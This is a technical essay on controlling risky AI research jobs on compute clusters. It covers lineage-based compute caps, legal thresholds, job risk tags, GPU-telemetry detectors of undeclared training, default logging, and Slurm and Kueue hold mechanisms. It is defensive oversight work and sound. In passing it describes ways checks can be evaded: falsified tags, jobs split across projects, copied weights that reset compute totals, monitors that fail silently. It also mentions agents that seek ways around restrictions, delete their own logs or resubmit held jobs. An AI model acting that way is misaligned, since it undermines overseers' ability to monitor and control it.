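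None of these limits stops a researcher from running many acceptable jobs one after another. Slurm's `GrpTRESMins` setting limits their combined use by giving a project a total budget in GPU-minutes. When the project uses it up, Slurm starts no more of its jobs and ends those still running. An agent that submitted the 20-minute fine-tuning job 1,000 times would stay under any reasonable per-job cap but use 333 GPU-hours of the project's budget.

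A compute budget in Slurm may not limit a project's total usage. To share machines fairly, Slurm normally gives past usage less weight over time, with a half-life of seven days unless administrators change it. Under that setting, a project with a budget of 100,000 GPU-hours could use about 69,000 every week without running out, or 3.6 million in a year. A laboratory that wants the budget to limit lifetime usage has to turn this decay off.

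The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, lends GPUs to outside researchers. Under its policy as of November 2025, Slurm ended any job after 48 hours, and researchers who needed longer had to message the staff, who decided case by case. Researchers with approved projects had no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, so the example job of 64 GPUs for two days would just fit within the rules.

The Center for AI Safety's cluster has 256 A100s, according to the *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Running all of them for 48 hours at 40% utilisation gives about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP. At that pace the cluster would need almost ten years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so its size limits a model's training compute far more than the 48-hour limit does. Staff also approve each project in advance, rather than reviewing each job, and exclude work that improves AI's general capabilities.

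### One model, many jobs

The 48-hour limit applies to a single job, but researchers can train a model over many jobs. Training programs save checkpoints partly so that a new job can resume training after a crash. Researchers can also use checkpoints to continue past a time limit, which is the normal way to do long training runs on many clusters.

Under the hypothetical cap of 100,000 GPU-hours per job, 70 jobs in a row, each just under the limit, would take a model past 10^25 FLOP without triggering a hold. A project budget would catch this only if all 70 jobs belonged to the same project. The jobs would often be split across projects, because one team pre-trains a model, another trains it to use tools, and a third adapts it for an experiment.

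The cap therefore has to follow the model's lineage:

```
total = compute_so_far(job.parent_checkpoint) + estimated_compute(job)
if total > model_cap:
    hold(job, approver = "safety-team")
```

A cap on total compute across jobs needs a reliable record of which checkpoint each job started from. If the record is missing, the rule must treat the total as unknown. Treating it as zero would give a fresh allowance to anyone who copied the weights to a new folder.

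The European Commission takes a similar approach when it counts a model's compute. If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the compute that went into those weights counts towards the new model. For a merged model, the system should add up the distinct jobs in the lineage, so that it counts a shared base model only once. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, two teams each spent another 10^23 fine-tuning it, and someone merges the results. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.62 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold, but the base training and both fine-tuning runs used only 8.2 × 10^24.

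Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, is a more serious problem for the count. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. A small model could therefore learn a good deal from a 10^26-FLOP teacher and still have a low total. A laboratory could address this by including the teacher in the student's lineage and holding the student for review whenever the teacher is over the cap.

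The Frontier Model Forum also leaves discarded branches out of a finished model's compute total, which is reasonable for describing that model. But discarded branches still matter for research risk, because somebody can run their stored weights. A lineage rule handles them correctly because it gives each checkpoint its own total, whether or not the checkpoint leads to a product.

### Legal thresholds

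Laws use these compute totals to decide which models create extra duties for their developers. A developer is allowed to keep training after crossing a legal threshold, but a cap on a cluster can stop the job.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as a less formal indicator that a model is general-purpose at all, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. This indicator can be wrong, and the Commission's guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP that aren't general-purpose because they only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather.

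California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. A laboratory that operates in all three places needs more than one threshold in its scheduler, but it can keep one total per model and compare it with each.

The EU rule gives laboratories a reason to keep that total up to date. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after reaching 10^25 FLOP, or after learning that it will. A developer that plans to stay below the threshold should still track its actual and expected compute. A cluster that adds up compute by lineage could send a warning automatically. Given the 30% margin of error, it should send the warning at about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure might already be 10^25.

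But these thresholds are of limited use for research risk. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Small modifications mostly fall outside the rules too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an outside company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The 20-minute fine-tuning job uses far less than that if the model it starts from was trained on a large amount of text.

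Fixed thresholds also cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Similarly, as a laboratory's ordinary experiments grew, a fixed cap would hold more of them for review, and reviewers would have less time for each.

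### How good a guide to risk is compute?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that more training compute tends to reduce a model's loss (its prediction error), that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and that more capable models can do more harm. Each link is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But compute is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts. A threshold is also hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute with the same methods usually gets a weaker model.

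Capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to choose which models to examine further, then use tests to decide what protection each one needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against using compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable. On a cluster, exceeding a cap is therefore a good reason to hold a job and examine it, but staying below the cap is no evidence that the job is safe.

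Hooker (2024), the best-known critic of compute thresholds, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. She calls the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and says people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. No model then in use met the 10^26 threshold in a US executive order (since revoked), so Hooker thinks the rule drew attention away from the harms of existing systems. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the thresholds are for.

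Both sides think compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide where to look first. Cohere, the AI company where Hooker worked, based its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* on her essay. The paper suggests using thresholds that change over time alongside other measures, and Heim and Koessler recommend much the same. A laboratory can follow this advice more easily than a legislature, because it can change a cap in an afternoon and see the results of its own tests.

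Later work gives more reasons to expect the correlation to weaken. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to inference-time compute, the processing a model uses while it answers. A model that reasons at length, or produces many answers and picks the best, can do more than its training compute would suggest. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) supports thresholds but describes them as imprecise. These are good reasons for caution, but we can't tell from them how much the correlation has weakened by 2026. Even if it is as strong as ever, the EU threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models, because tens of models exceed it.

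Inference-time compute is a bigger problem for regulators than for laboratories, because a law based on training totals doesn't cover it, while a research cluster's scheduler can count the GPU time it uses. When a researcher runs the model on 64 GPUs allocated to her job, the scheduler counts the time as usual. But if she uses the shared inference engine, the scheduler can count only the engine's total GPU time, not her job's share. The engine would have to meter each job's output and count it against the project's budget.

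Research on better methods is harder to cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 innovations and found that nine used negligible FLOP. Some of these made a calculation more efficient without changing its result, so checking them didn't require a full training run. Testing them at scale required a lot of hardware, but only briefly. A limit on the number of GPUs might block such a test, but a limit on total FLOP would not.

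A more efficient training method could let a laboratory build a stronger model within the same cap. GPU-hours alone can't distinguish a short test of such a method from a routine hardware check, so the system would need information about the experiment's purpose.

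## What must a job declare, and what should be recorded by default?

A scheduler can count a job's GPUs and time how long it runs, but most other facts that a risk rule needs must come from elsewhere. The researcher supplies some as risk tags, required labels that state a property relevant to risk, such as whether safeguards are off. Stored records of models and datasets supply others, and the firewall, storage system and inference engine can detect a few directly. These sources aren't equally reliable. The mislabelled version of the 64-GPU job passed every check that relied on what somebody had written about it.

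### Nine tags

The rule for that job used two tags, `tools` and `classifiers`. More rules need more tags, but each one is another thing to get wrong. The example scheme below has nine tags, filled in for the researcher who is fine-tuning an agent to use command-line tools.

| Tag | Allowed values | The 64-GPU job | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `base_model` | The ID of a stored checkpoint | `coder-12` | Measured by the storage system |
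| `capability_tier` | `standard`, `high`, `critical`, `unknown` | `high` | Inherited from the base model |
| `work` | `training`, `evaluation`, `data-processing`, `other` | `training` | Declared, then compared with GPU activity |
| `data_class` | `public`, `internal`, `personal`, `hazardous` | `internal` | Inherited from the datasets |
| `tools` | `on`, `off` | `on` | Declared, then compared with the sandbox's records |
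| `outbound_network` | `closed`, `listed`, `open` | `open` | Measured by the firewall |
| `classifiers` | `on`, `partial`, `off` | `off` | Declared, then compared with the inference engine's records |
| `owner` | A current employee | The researcher | Declared, then checked against the staff directory |
| `approval` | The number of an approval, or `none` | `none` | Declared, then checked against the approval records |

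The capability tier is the laboratory's grade for how dangerous a model's skills could be. A `listed` network lets the job reach only approved addresses. The `classifiers` tag includes the value `partial` for the model with half its safeguards off, which the staff handbook covered and the code did not. The rule for the 64-GPU job holds a job only when `classifiers` equals `off`, so a job tagged `partial` would still run. That condition should become "anything other than `on`". Whoever adds a value to a tag has to reread every rule that uses the tag.

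The owner can differ from the account that submitted the job, because an agent may have submitted it. The owner has to be a person who can answer questions about the job at any hour.

An approval number is useful only if the approval covers this particular job. To check this, the approval record can include a fingerprint of the configuration file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If the researcher edits the file after the safety team approves it, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the record. Raj reports that OpenAI requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is acceptably safe in its setting.

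No tag records the experiment's purpose. A plain sentence describing it would help a reviewer, but a fixed list of purposes would be too coarse to separate a test of a new training method from a hardware check. No instrument can confirm that the stated purpose is true.

### What a model inherits

A researcher may not know her base model's capability tier, and she shouldn't have to. The system can look it up if it has the model's lineage. The simplest rule gives a new checkpoint the highest tier among its parents until tests justify a different one. A checkpoint with no recorded parents gets `unknown`, which other rules should treat like `critical`.

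The tier a checkpoint inherits from its parent is a provisional minimum. Training that makes an agent better at command-line tools might also make it better at breaking into computers, so the new checkpoint may belong in a higher tier. The record should also state whether anyone has tested the checkpoint since its last training job.

Lineage is most useful when the laboratory learns about a model's risk after other work already depends on it. Suppose that on the second day of the 64-GPU job, testers move `coder-12` from `high` to `critical`. The system can then find every checkpoint that descends from it and every job now using those checkpoints, and raise their tiers within minutes. Without lineage, someone would have to ask around. It's less clear what to do about a parent when its descendant turns out to be critical, because the parent may already have had the skill or the fine-tuning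 may have created it. The laboratory should test the parent before relabelling it.

A merged dataset can likewise take the strictest class among its sources. A model trained on personal data should also carry a restriction, since it may reproduce passages from that data. But if models inherit restrictions, the tag could become useless, because most models in a laboratory descend from a few others, and after a few years nearly all of them might have a restricted ancestor. People need a way to lower a class, for example after removing the personal records from a dataset, and the system should record who lowered it and why.

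The storage system is the best source for lineage because it handles every checkpoint that a job opens or saves, while a configuration file can name the wrong parent by mistake. Fingerprints help identify copies, since an exact copy has the same fingerprint even in a different folder. But converting the weights to a different number format changes the fingerprint, so conversions also have to run as recorded jobs.

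### Compulsory tags and honest ones

A rule that uses only declared fields can't be more accurate than the declarations. Suppose researchers submit 500 jobs a month that should trigger the hold for unscreened agents, and 2% of them wrongly declare `classifiers = "on"` because the setting came from a copied file. The scheduler holds 490 and runs the other ten, which look exactly like compliant jobs in its records.

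Random checks can find such errors but give only a loose estimate of how common they are. If an auditor examines 100 randomly chosen jobs tagged `on` and finds every tag correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Among 10,000 such jobs, up to about 300 tags could be wrong.

Making a field compulsory is easy. Slurm comes with a plugin, `require_timelimit`, that SchedMD says forces every job to specify a time limit. *Job Submission Lua Plugin*, a guide from TensorWave, which runs Slurm clusters for customers, suggests a script to ensure that jobs have comments for tracking resources. Such a check can only ensure that a comment exists, so a researcher could satisfy it with the word "test".

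The time limit is likely to be more accurate than the comment because Slurm acts on it. Users who request too little time lose the job when it reaches the limit, and those who request too much may wait longer to start, because short jobs fit more easily into gaps in the schedule. With `classifiers`, users have an incentive to answer falsely, because the true answer means waiting for approval and the false one lets the job start.

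A harmless default makes this worse, because if the launcher fills in `classifiers = "on"` for everybody, nobody can later distinguish a researcher who checked the setting from one who never looked at it. Even if the tag is wrong, the researcher who never looked hasn't lied. Defaulting to `off` would work only until people tired of waiting added `on` to their shared configuration files. Having the launcher copy the real setting from the configuration file is better. Where it can't, it should either leave the tag empty and refuse the job, or offer `unknown` as an option and have the rules treat it as `off`.

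Accurate labels also take a lot of work to add after a job has run. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) released monitoring logs from a research cluster, including processor and memory use and file system activity, and named finding policy violations as one use for them. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) described the reliably labelled part of the data, which was about 2 GB out of more than 2 TB. To produce it, the team ran well-known neural networks and labelled the jobs by hand.

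### When a tag and a measurement disagree

A difference between a declared and a measured value can itself trigger a rule. For the mislabelled 64-GPU job, the rule would compare the tag with the inference engine's own record:

```
if job.classifiers == "on" and engine.classifiers(job) != "on":
    stop_output(job)
    notify(job.owner, "safety-team")
```

A mismatch between a job's declared and recorded values can be informative even when neither is worrying. Training and data processing are both ordinary work, but a job tagged `data-processing` that is updating a model's weights needs an explanation. The cause will usually be a mistake, and if many people make the same one, the tag probably has a confusing name.

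The comparison should also cover work that has no tags. A cluster can match busy GPUs against the jobs in the scheduler's records and investigate any without a matching job. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (in Russian), OpenAI does something similar for its register of job identifiers, constantly checking for models running outside the system.

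Comparing a tag with the property it describes finds a mismatch only once the job is running. If the tag controls the property, as with a firewall that opens only for approved jobs, the two can't disagree. The inference engine could similarly turn the classifiers on for every job unless the tag is `off` and the approval records contain a matching entry. A researcher who wrote `on` by mistake would then see strange scores because the classifiers were running, and would have a reason to correct the tag.

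Other tags can't work like this, because no switch can make a dataset public or turn training into evaluation. For `data_class`, the system depends on the data's lineage and on whoever first classified it, but it can at least check `work` against GPU activity.

### Recognising a job from its GPU activity

Training involves a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update, while inference involves only the forward pass. These steps use a GPU's processor and memory to different degrees, so software can learn to distinguish training from inference using measurements such as power draw and memory use.

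Tang and colleagues used 3,430 labelled jobs to test whether software could identify which of 26 classes of neural network for images, language and graphs a job was running. The software used about 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was right 93.02% of the time on samples from the middle of a job but only 81.80% of the time on the first minute, perhaps because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network. A classifier like this is therefore better suited to checking a running job than to deciding whether a job may start.

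The later studies try to detect whether a GPU is training a model, which is easier and closer to what the `work` tag needs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters that Nvidia GPUs already provide, read once a second. Across nine GPU models, a random forest separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and accuracy was almost the same with five seconds of data as with 30. Reading the counters doesn't measurably slow the job, but Rahman and Tajdari report that a detailed profiler adds 1,200% to 5,300% overhead, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

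Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around a GPU's power cable and sampled the current about ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training.

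They argue for an outside probe because whoever operates the machine controls the software that reads its built-in counters. That matters to a government inspecting a laboratory, but much less to a laboratory checking its own researchers' tags, provided that the researchers don't administer the machines. The free counters are probably good enough for that check.

Even with 98.2% accuracy, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would produce mostly false flags on a busy cluster where mislabelled training jobs are rare. It found 98.9% of the work that was training but wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't. Suppose a laboratory applies it to 10,000 jobs with tags other than `training`, of which 20 are actually training. It would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag about 305, so only 6% of the flags would be correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of the flags were correct because training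 was common. The laboratory could raise the threshold for a flag, but it would then miss more mislabelled jobs.

The classifier can also fail on hardware it wasn't fitted to. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to one datacentre GPU model and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%. When they fitted it to a consumer card and tested it on datacentre GPUs, accuracy often fell below 50%. A laboratory that buys a new generation of GPUs should expect to refit the classifier.

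### Comparing a job with its declaration

A different method does not need examples of every kind of misreported work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current while it did the work its operator had declared, and fitted a model only to those recordings. The software then scored each five-second stretch of new data by how much it differed from the declared work, and flagged scores above a threshold. In a monitoring test, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training during declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

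An alarm from this method means that the GPU's activity doesn't match the declaration, not necessarily that the GPU is training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. A laboratory needs this comparison to check a job against its `work` tag, but the declared recordings have to be complete. Kimpson found two ways they could be incomplete, one far easier to notice than the other.

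If the recordings contained only a model generating text, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle. Such a monitor is useless, but an operator would notice the problem immediately. The other failure was harder to notice. Kimpson used one set of recordings to train the monitor to recognize declared work and another to set the alarm threshold, which was the score that 5% of the second set exceeded. When idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second, it received high scores and raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

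Kimpson exposed this fault with a simple test of whether the monitor would flag ordinary training. The working version flagged all of it, and the broken version flagged 0.17%. A laboratory that compares tags with measurements should run such a test regularly, whatever method it uses, because a lack of alarms can also mean that the monitor is broken.

The false alarm rate is harder to judge because nearly all of the 8.8 hours was idle time, and Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. If every GPU in the 64-GPU job had its own monitor and the same rate applied, the job would produce about 350 false alarms in two days (3,072 GPU-hours). The recordings should also span several sessions, because conditions drift. A reference from about four minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

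The method suits an agreement under which an operator lists a few permitted activities. But researchers on a research cluster keep inventing new kinds of job, and each one would set off alarms until somebody recorded it. For the `work` tag, a learned classifier that distinguishes training from inference looks more practical.

Measuring a whole building's power avoids having one alarm per GPU but gives less information. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a datacentre's power draw and looked for the regular rhythm of many GPUs training in step. Using two meter readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs against a background of declared inference, at a 1% false alarm rate. Somebody is nearly always training something on a research cluster, so it is more useful to know which job is doing it, and a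 site-wide meter can't show that.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to separate as they converge technically. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because a job generates thousands of attempts between updates. Several of the most important tags also can't be inferred from GPU activity. For the 64-GPU job, GPU activity would correctly confirm `work = "training"` whether the classifiers were on or off.

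### What to log without asking

A measurement made while a job runs is lost unless something stores it. A laboratory also needs records for questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. These are the ones worth keeping for every job, and each should come from a system that the job doesn't control:

| Record | Where to collect it | What it can answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and tags, with every edit | Scheduler | What did the researcher ask for, and what did she change? |
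| Code version | Launcher, checked against the code store | Which program ran? |
| Lineage | Checkpoint store | Which other models could have the same fault? |
| Network connections | Firewall | Which outside addresses did the job reach? |
| Tool calls | Sandbox | Which commands did the agent run? |
| Model output | Inference engine | What did the model write before each command? |

The recorded code version has to include changes that the researcher hasn't yet saved to the shared code, because the experiment is often meant to test those changes. The log should also include refused requests. TensorWave's sample script logs the user, the job's name and the GPUs requested before it decides whether to accept the job. If somebody withdraws a held job and submits the same one a minute later with `classifiers = "on"`, the two entries together show that the tag changed, which is more useful to know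 than either tag alone.

Records should keep an agent's tool calls and output together, in order. A command to download a file looks unremarkable unless the reader can also see that the agent was looking for a way around a restriction. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents examines the entire trajectory, meaning everything an agent does in a session, instead of one action at a time. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier settings in which a model had misbehaved. A laboratory can run such a test only if it has kept enough detail to reconstruct those settings.

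Logging should be on by default. If researchers had to turn it on, they would do so for the experiments they expected to be interesting, but an accident is more likely to come from one that everybody thought was routine. Logging by default also makes a missing log informative, which it wouldn't be if most jobs had none. It means that either somebody requested an exception, with their name and reason on file, or something broke. Exceptions make sense for bulky records such as model output, but records of configuration, lineage and network connections are small enough that nobody should need an exception for them.

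Researchers need to read their own logs but shouldn't be able to edit or delete them. This is more pressing with agents, which often work with their user's permissions and, while tidying up files, could delete the only record of what they did. The usual protection is an append-only store on separate machines, where a job can add entries but cannot change old ones. Somebody still has to delete data eventually because of cost or privacy law. That person should not be the job's owner, and each deletion should be logged with its date, scope and reason.

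### The price of keeping everything

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping these records. For the 64-GPU job, nine counters read once a second produce about 100 million readings in two days, or 0.8 GB at eight bytes each. If each GPU generates 1,000 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes of text per token, the model's output takes up 44 GB. Checkpoints can take far more. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, one checkpoint is 16 GB, and saving one every hour for two days takes 768 GB. A laboratory short of space should therefore delete old checkpoints first and keep their lineage entries. Raw electrical traces would take the most space, about 4.4 TB for 64 GPUs at Kimpson's sampling rate.

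Privacy is a better reason for restraint in logging. Tool calls can contain passwords, and output can contain personal details from the training data. Output from a model with its safeguards off may include instructions that the laboratory would never release, so the laboratory has to protect the log too. As Rahman and Tajdari point out, GPU counters don't have this problem because they reveal no code, weights or training data. A laboratory can let many people see the counters and network summaries, and limit the full text of tool calls and output to investigators who state a reason.

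Clusters can store more records than people can read, so software has to do most of the reading. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories, which a small team can handle. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company estimates its newer continuous monitoring uses roughly 20% extra compute relative to the work it monitors, which for the 64-GPU job would be another 614 GPU-hours.

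## When should a job be held automatically?

An automatic hold makes sense for a job that could do lasting harm and can wait. Holds also need to be few, which is harder to achieve. When dangerous jobs are rare, even an accurate check will hold mostly harmless ones, and reviewers who see little else may stop reading carefully.

### Who can release a job in Slurm

Slurm has two kinds of hold, and a risk rule needs the kind that only an administrator can release. SchedMD's *scontrol*, the manual page for Slurm's administrative command, explains that when an administrator holds a job, Slurm places an admin-hold, which only an administrator can release. When the job's owner holds it, Slurm places a user-hold, which the owner can release. Administrators can also place a user-hold, with the command `uhold`, so that the owner can restart the job without their help. A user-hold is little more than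 a warning, because the researcher can clear it with one command.

According to the manual, the type of hold depends on who gives the command. But the rule for the 64-GPU job sets the job's priority to zero inside the submission script. A laboratory should therefore use an ordinary account to confirm that the owner can't release a job held this way.

The owner can still edit a job while it is held. If the owner changes it after the reviewer has read it but before the reviewer releases it, the version that runs has not been reviewed. The script that checks edits should therefore withdraw any approval when the job changes. The approval should be stored in the `AdminComment` field, which only a Slurm administrator can set.

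Reviewers should also release jobs by number rather than by name. If given a name, Slurm's release command tries to release every job with that name, and an agent may have given 40 jobs the same name.

### Kueue's checks and gates

Kueue, a queueing add-on for Kubernetes, keeps each job suspended until admitting it, then clears the job's `suspend` field. A rule that only set this field would therefore not hold the job for long. Kueue has two mechanisms that can hold a job longer, and they differ in what happens to the GPUs during the hold.

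One way to hold a job automatically is an admission check. According to Kueue's *Admission*, Kueue first reserves quota, the job's share of the cluster's resources, and then waits for the checks, which can include a laboratory's own software. Kueue's *Admission Check* lists four states for each check. Kueue admits the job once every check is `Ready` and keeps it waiting while any is `Pending`. `Retry` returns the quota and puts the job back in the queue, while `Rejected` deactivates the job. Administrators can also limit a check to certain types of machine, such as those with internet access.

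Reserving quota for a job while it waits for a check works well when software finishes the check in seconds, but it is wasteful when a person does the review, because other jobs can't use the reserved quota. If a 64-GPU job reaches the check at 6 pm and a reviewer reads it at 8 the next morning, the cluster loses up to 896 GPU-hours.

The other mechanism, the `admission-gated-by` annotation, holds a job before it reserves anything. It lists one or more gates, so a job could need approval from both the safety team and the team responsible for hazardous data. Kueue's *Labels and Annotations* says that gates can be added only when the job is created, and that later edits can only remove them. A mutating rule can add the gate at submission, but as with the `suspend` field, a validating rule has to stop the researcher from removing it herself. The feature has been on by default since Kueue 0.19.

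Both mechanisms can miss a job that has no queue label, because Kueue may not manage such a job unless administrators configure it to. The job could then start without a check or a gate, so the submission rules should reject it or add the label.

### Stopping a job that has already started

A job held before it starts loses no progress and hasn't done anything yet. Once a job is running, the laboratory has to choose how to stop it.

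| Method | What happens to the job | What happens to the machines | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm `hold`, before the start | It waits in the queue | Other jobs can use them | None |
| Slurm `hold`, after the start | It keeps running | The job keeps them | None |
| Slurm `suspend` | Its processes freeze | Other jobs can use the CPUs | None, if it resumes properly |
| Slurm `requeuehold` | It returns to the queue, on hold | Other jobs can use them | Anything since the last checkpoint |
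| Kueue gate, before the start | It waits in the queue | Other jobs can use them | None |
| Kubernetes `suspend`, after the start | Its containers stop | Other jobs can use them | Anything it hasn't saved |

Holding a running job in Slurm (the second row) sets its priority to zero, but that has no effect unless the job later returns to the queue. If an automatic response to an alert used `hold`, the agent would keep working, even though the job's priority and the reason in its record had changed.

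Freezing a job with `suspend` preserves its progress, but Slurm may give its CPUs to another job, and the two jobs can compete for them when the first resumes. In many cases, SchedMD recommends sending the job a stop signal through `scancel` instead, because the job then keeps its CPUs. With either method, if the agent's sandboxes run on other machines, a command already running there can continue. For the 64-GPU job, the system should therefore close the network connection and stop the sandboxes before it freezes the training program.

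In Kubernetes, suspending a running job ends its containers after a grace period in which they can save their work. If the 64-GPU job saves a checkpoint every hour and can't write another in time, it loses up to 64 GPU-hours, or 32 on average. Kubernetes resets the job's deadline timer when the job resumes. A job with a 48-hour deadline that is suspended after 47 hours gets another 48, so a laboratory that uses the deadline to cap compute needs to track the job's total running time itself.

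Kueue can also stop a job after admitting it. If an admission check changes to `Retry` or `Rejected`, Kueue evicts the job even if it is already running. A check that looks up the base model's capability tier could stop the 64-GPU job when testers move `coder-12` from `high` to `critical`. But if an administrator adds a new check to a queue, jobs that Kueue has already admitted will keep running, so somebody has to look for any that would break the new rule.

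### What a hold rule should specify

The earlier rule named a condition and a team. A more complete version might look like this:

```
hold "unscreened-agent-online":
    when         = job.gpus >= 8 and job.tools == "on"
                   and job.classifiers != "on"
                   and job.outbound_network == "open"
    reviewer     = safety_rota.on_duty
    answer_by    = 4 hours
    if_no_answer = call the deputy; after 8 hours, return the job unapproved
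    reason       = "This agent would have open internet access without
                    classifiers. Turn them on, or limit the network to
                    approved addresses, and the job needs no review."
```

The trigger requires four conditions at once because many jobs use eight GPUs or run without classifiers. Holding all of them would make it hard to spot the few that run an unscreened agent on an open network.

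One person on duty reviews each held job, because everyone on a team's mailing list can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The job's owner shouldn't judge whether it is safe, because a researcher waiting for results has a reason to release her own job. OpenAI does let users decide whether to continue after its monitor pauses a long agent session, but that is reasonable when the question is whether the agent misunderstood their instructions.

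The rule also has to specify what happens if nobody answers. A job that hasn't started should stay on hold, since otherwise an agent submitting work around the clock would get its riskiest jobs through at 3 am. Returning the job after eight hours at least gives the researcher a definite answer. A running job continues until somebody stops it, so the safer default is to pause it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) similarly expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

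A good reason for a hold tells the researcher how to make the job safer, so she may not need a reviewer. Slurm always passes the submission script's message back to the user, even when the script accepts the job. Kueue stores a message with each admission check, but in a separate record called a Workload, where Kueue's *Troubleshooting Jobs* directs users whose jobs are suspended. The launcher should copy the message to where the researcher or her agent will see it. Otherwise, an agent may see only that the job won't start, then cancel and resubmit it.

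The same message also shows which tag to falsify, which is one more reason to base the trigger on measured values.

### Why most holds are false alarms

Suppose a laboratory runs 20,000 jobs a day, and 20 of them need a person's review. Even a check that flags 90% of those 20 and only 2% of the other 19,980 would hold about 418 jobs a day, of which just 18 need review.

| | 2% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
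|---|---|---|
| Warranted holds | 18 | 18 |
| Harmless jobs held | 400 | 20 |
| Total holds | 418 | 38 |
| Share of holds that are warranted | 4% | 47% |
| Reviewer time, at ten minutes each | 70 hours | 6 hours |

The laboratory would need almost nine people reviewing holds for eight hours a day at 2%, but only one at 0.1%. The check misses two dangerous jobs a day in both cases.

The general formula is:

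share warranted = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, the fraction of all jobs that need review; d is the fraction of those jobs that the check flags; and f is the false-alarm rate, the fraction of harmless jobs that it flags. With b at 0.001 and d at 0.9, half the holds are warranted when f is about 0.0009. The false-alarm rate must therefore be about as low as the base rate for reviewers to see as many dangerous jobs as harmless ones. Improving detection hardly helps, because a check that caught all 20 dangerous jobs but still flagged 2% of the rest would hold 420 jobs, with fewer than 5% of the holds warranted.

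The classifier that recognises training from GPU activity has the same problem, so it shouldn't trigger holds by itself.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to add conditions to the trigger. Suppose 2% of harmless jobs run without classifiers, and one in 20 of those also has an agent with open network access. A rule that requires both conditions holds 0.1% of harmless jobs instead of 2%. But a narrower trigger can miss dangerous jobs. If the extra condition reduced detection from 90% to 60%, the rule would hold 12 of 20 dangerous jobs and let eight run. A laboratory can reduce this risk by holding only the jobs that meet the narrow trigger, while recording all jobs that meet the broad one and reviewing a random sample of them.

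Grouping similar jobs can save reviewers more time. An agent might submit 100 versions of an experiment that differ only in the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. One approval could cover them all, as long as it lists the settings that may vary and the system checks each job against that list.

The figure of 20 dangerous jobs is an assumption, and a real laboratory would have trouble measuring it. If one job in 1,000 needs review, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none about 37% of the time.

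### A hard stop in two hospitals

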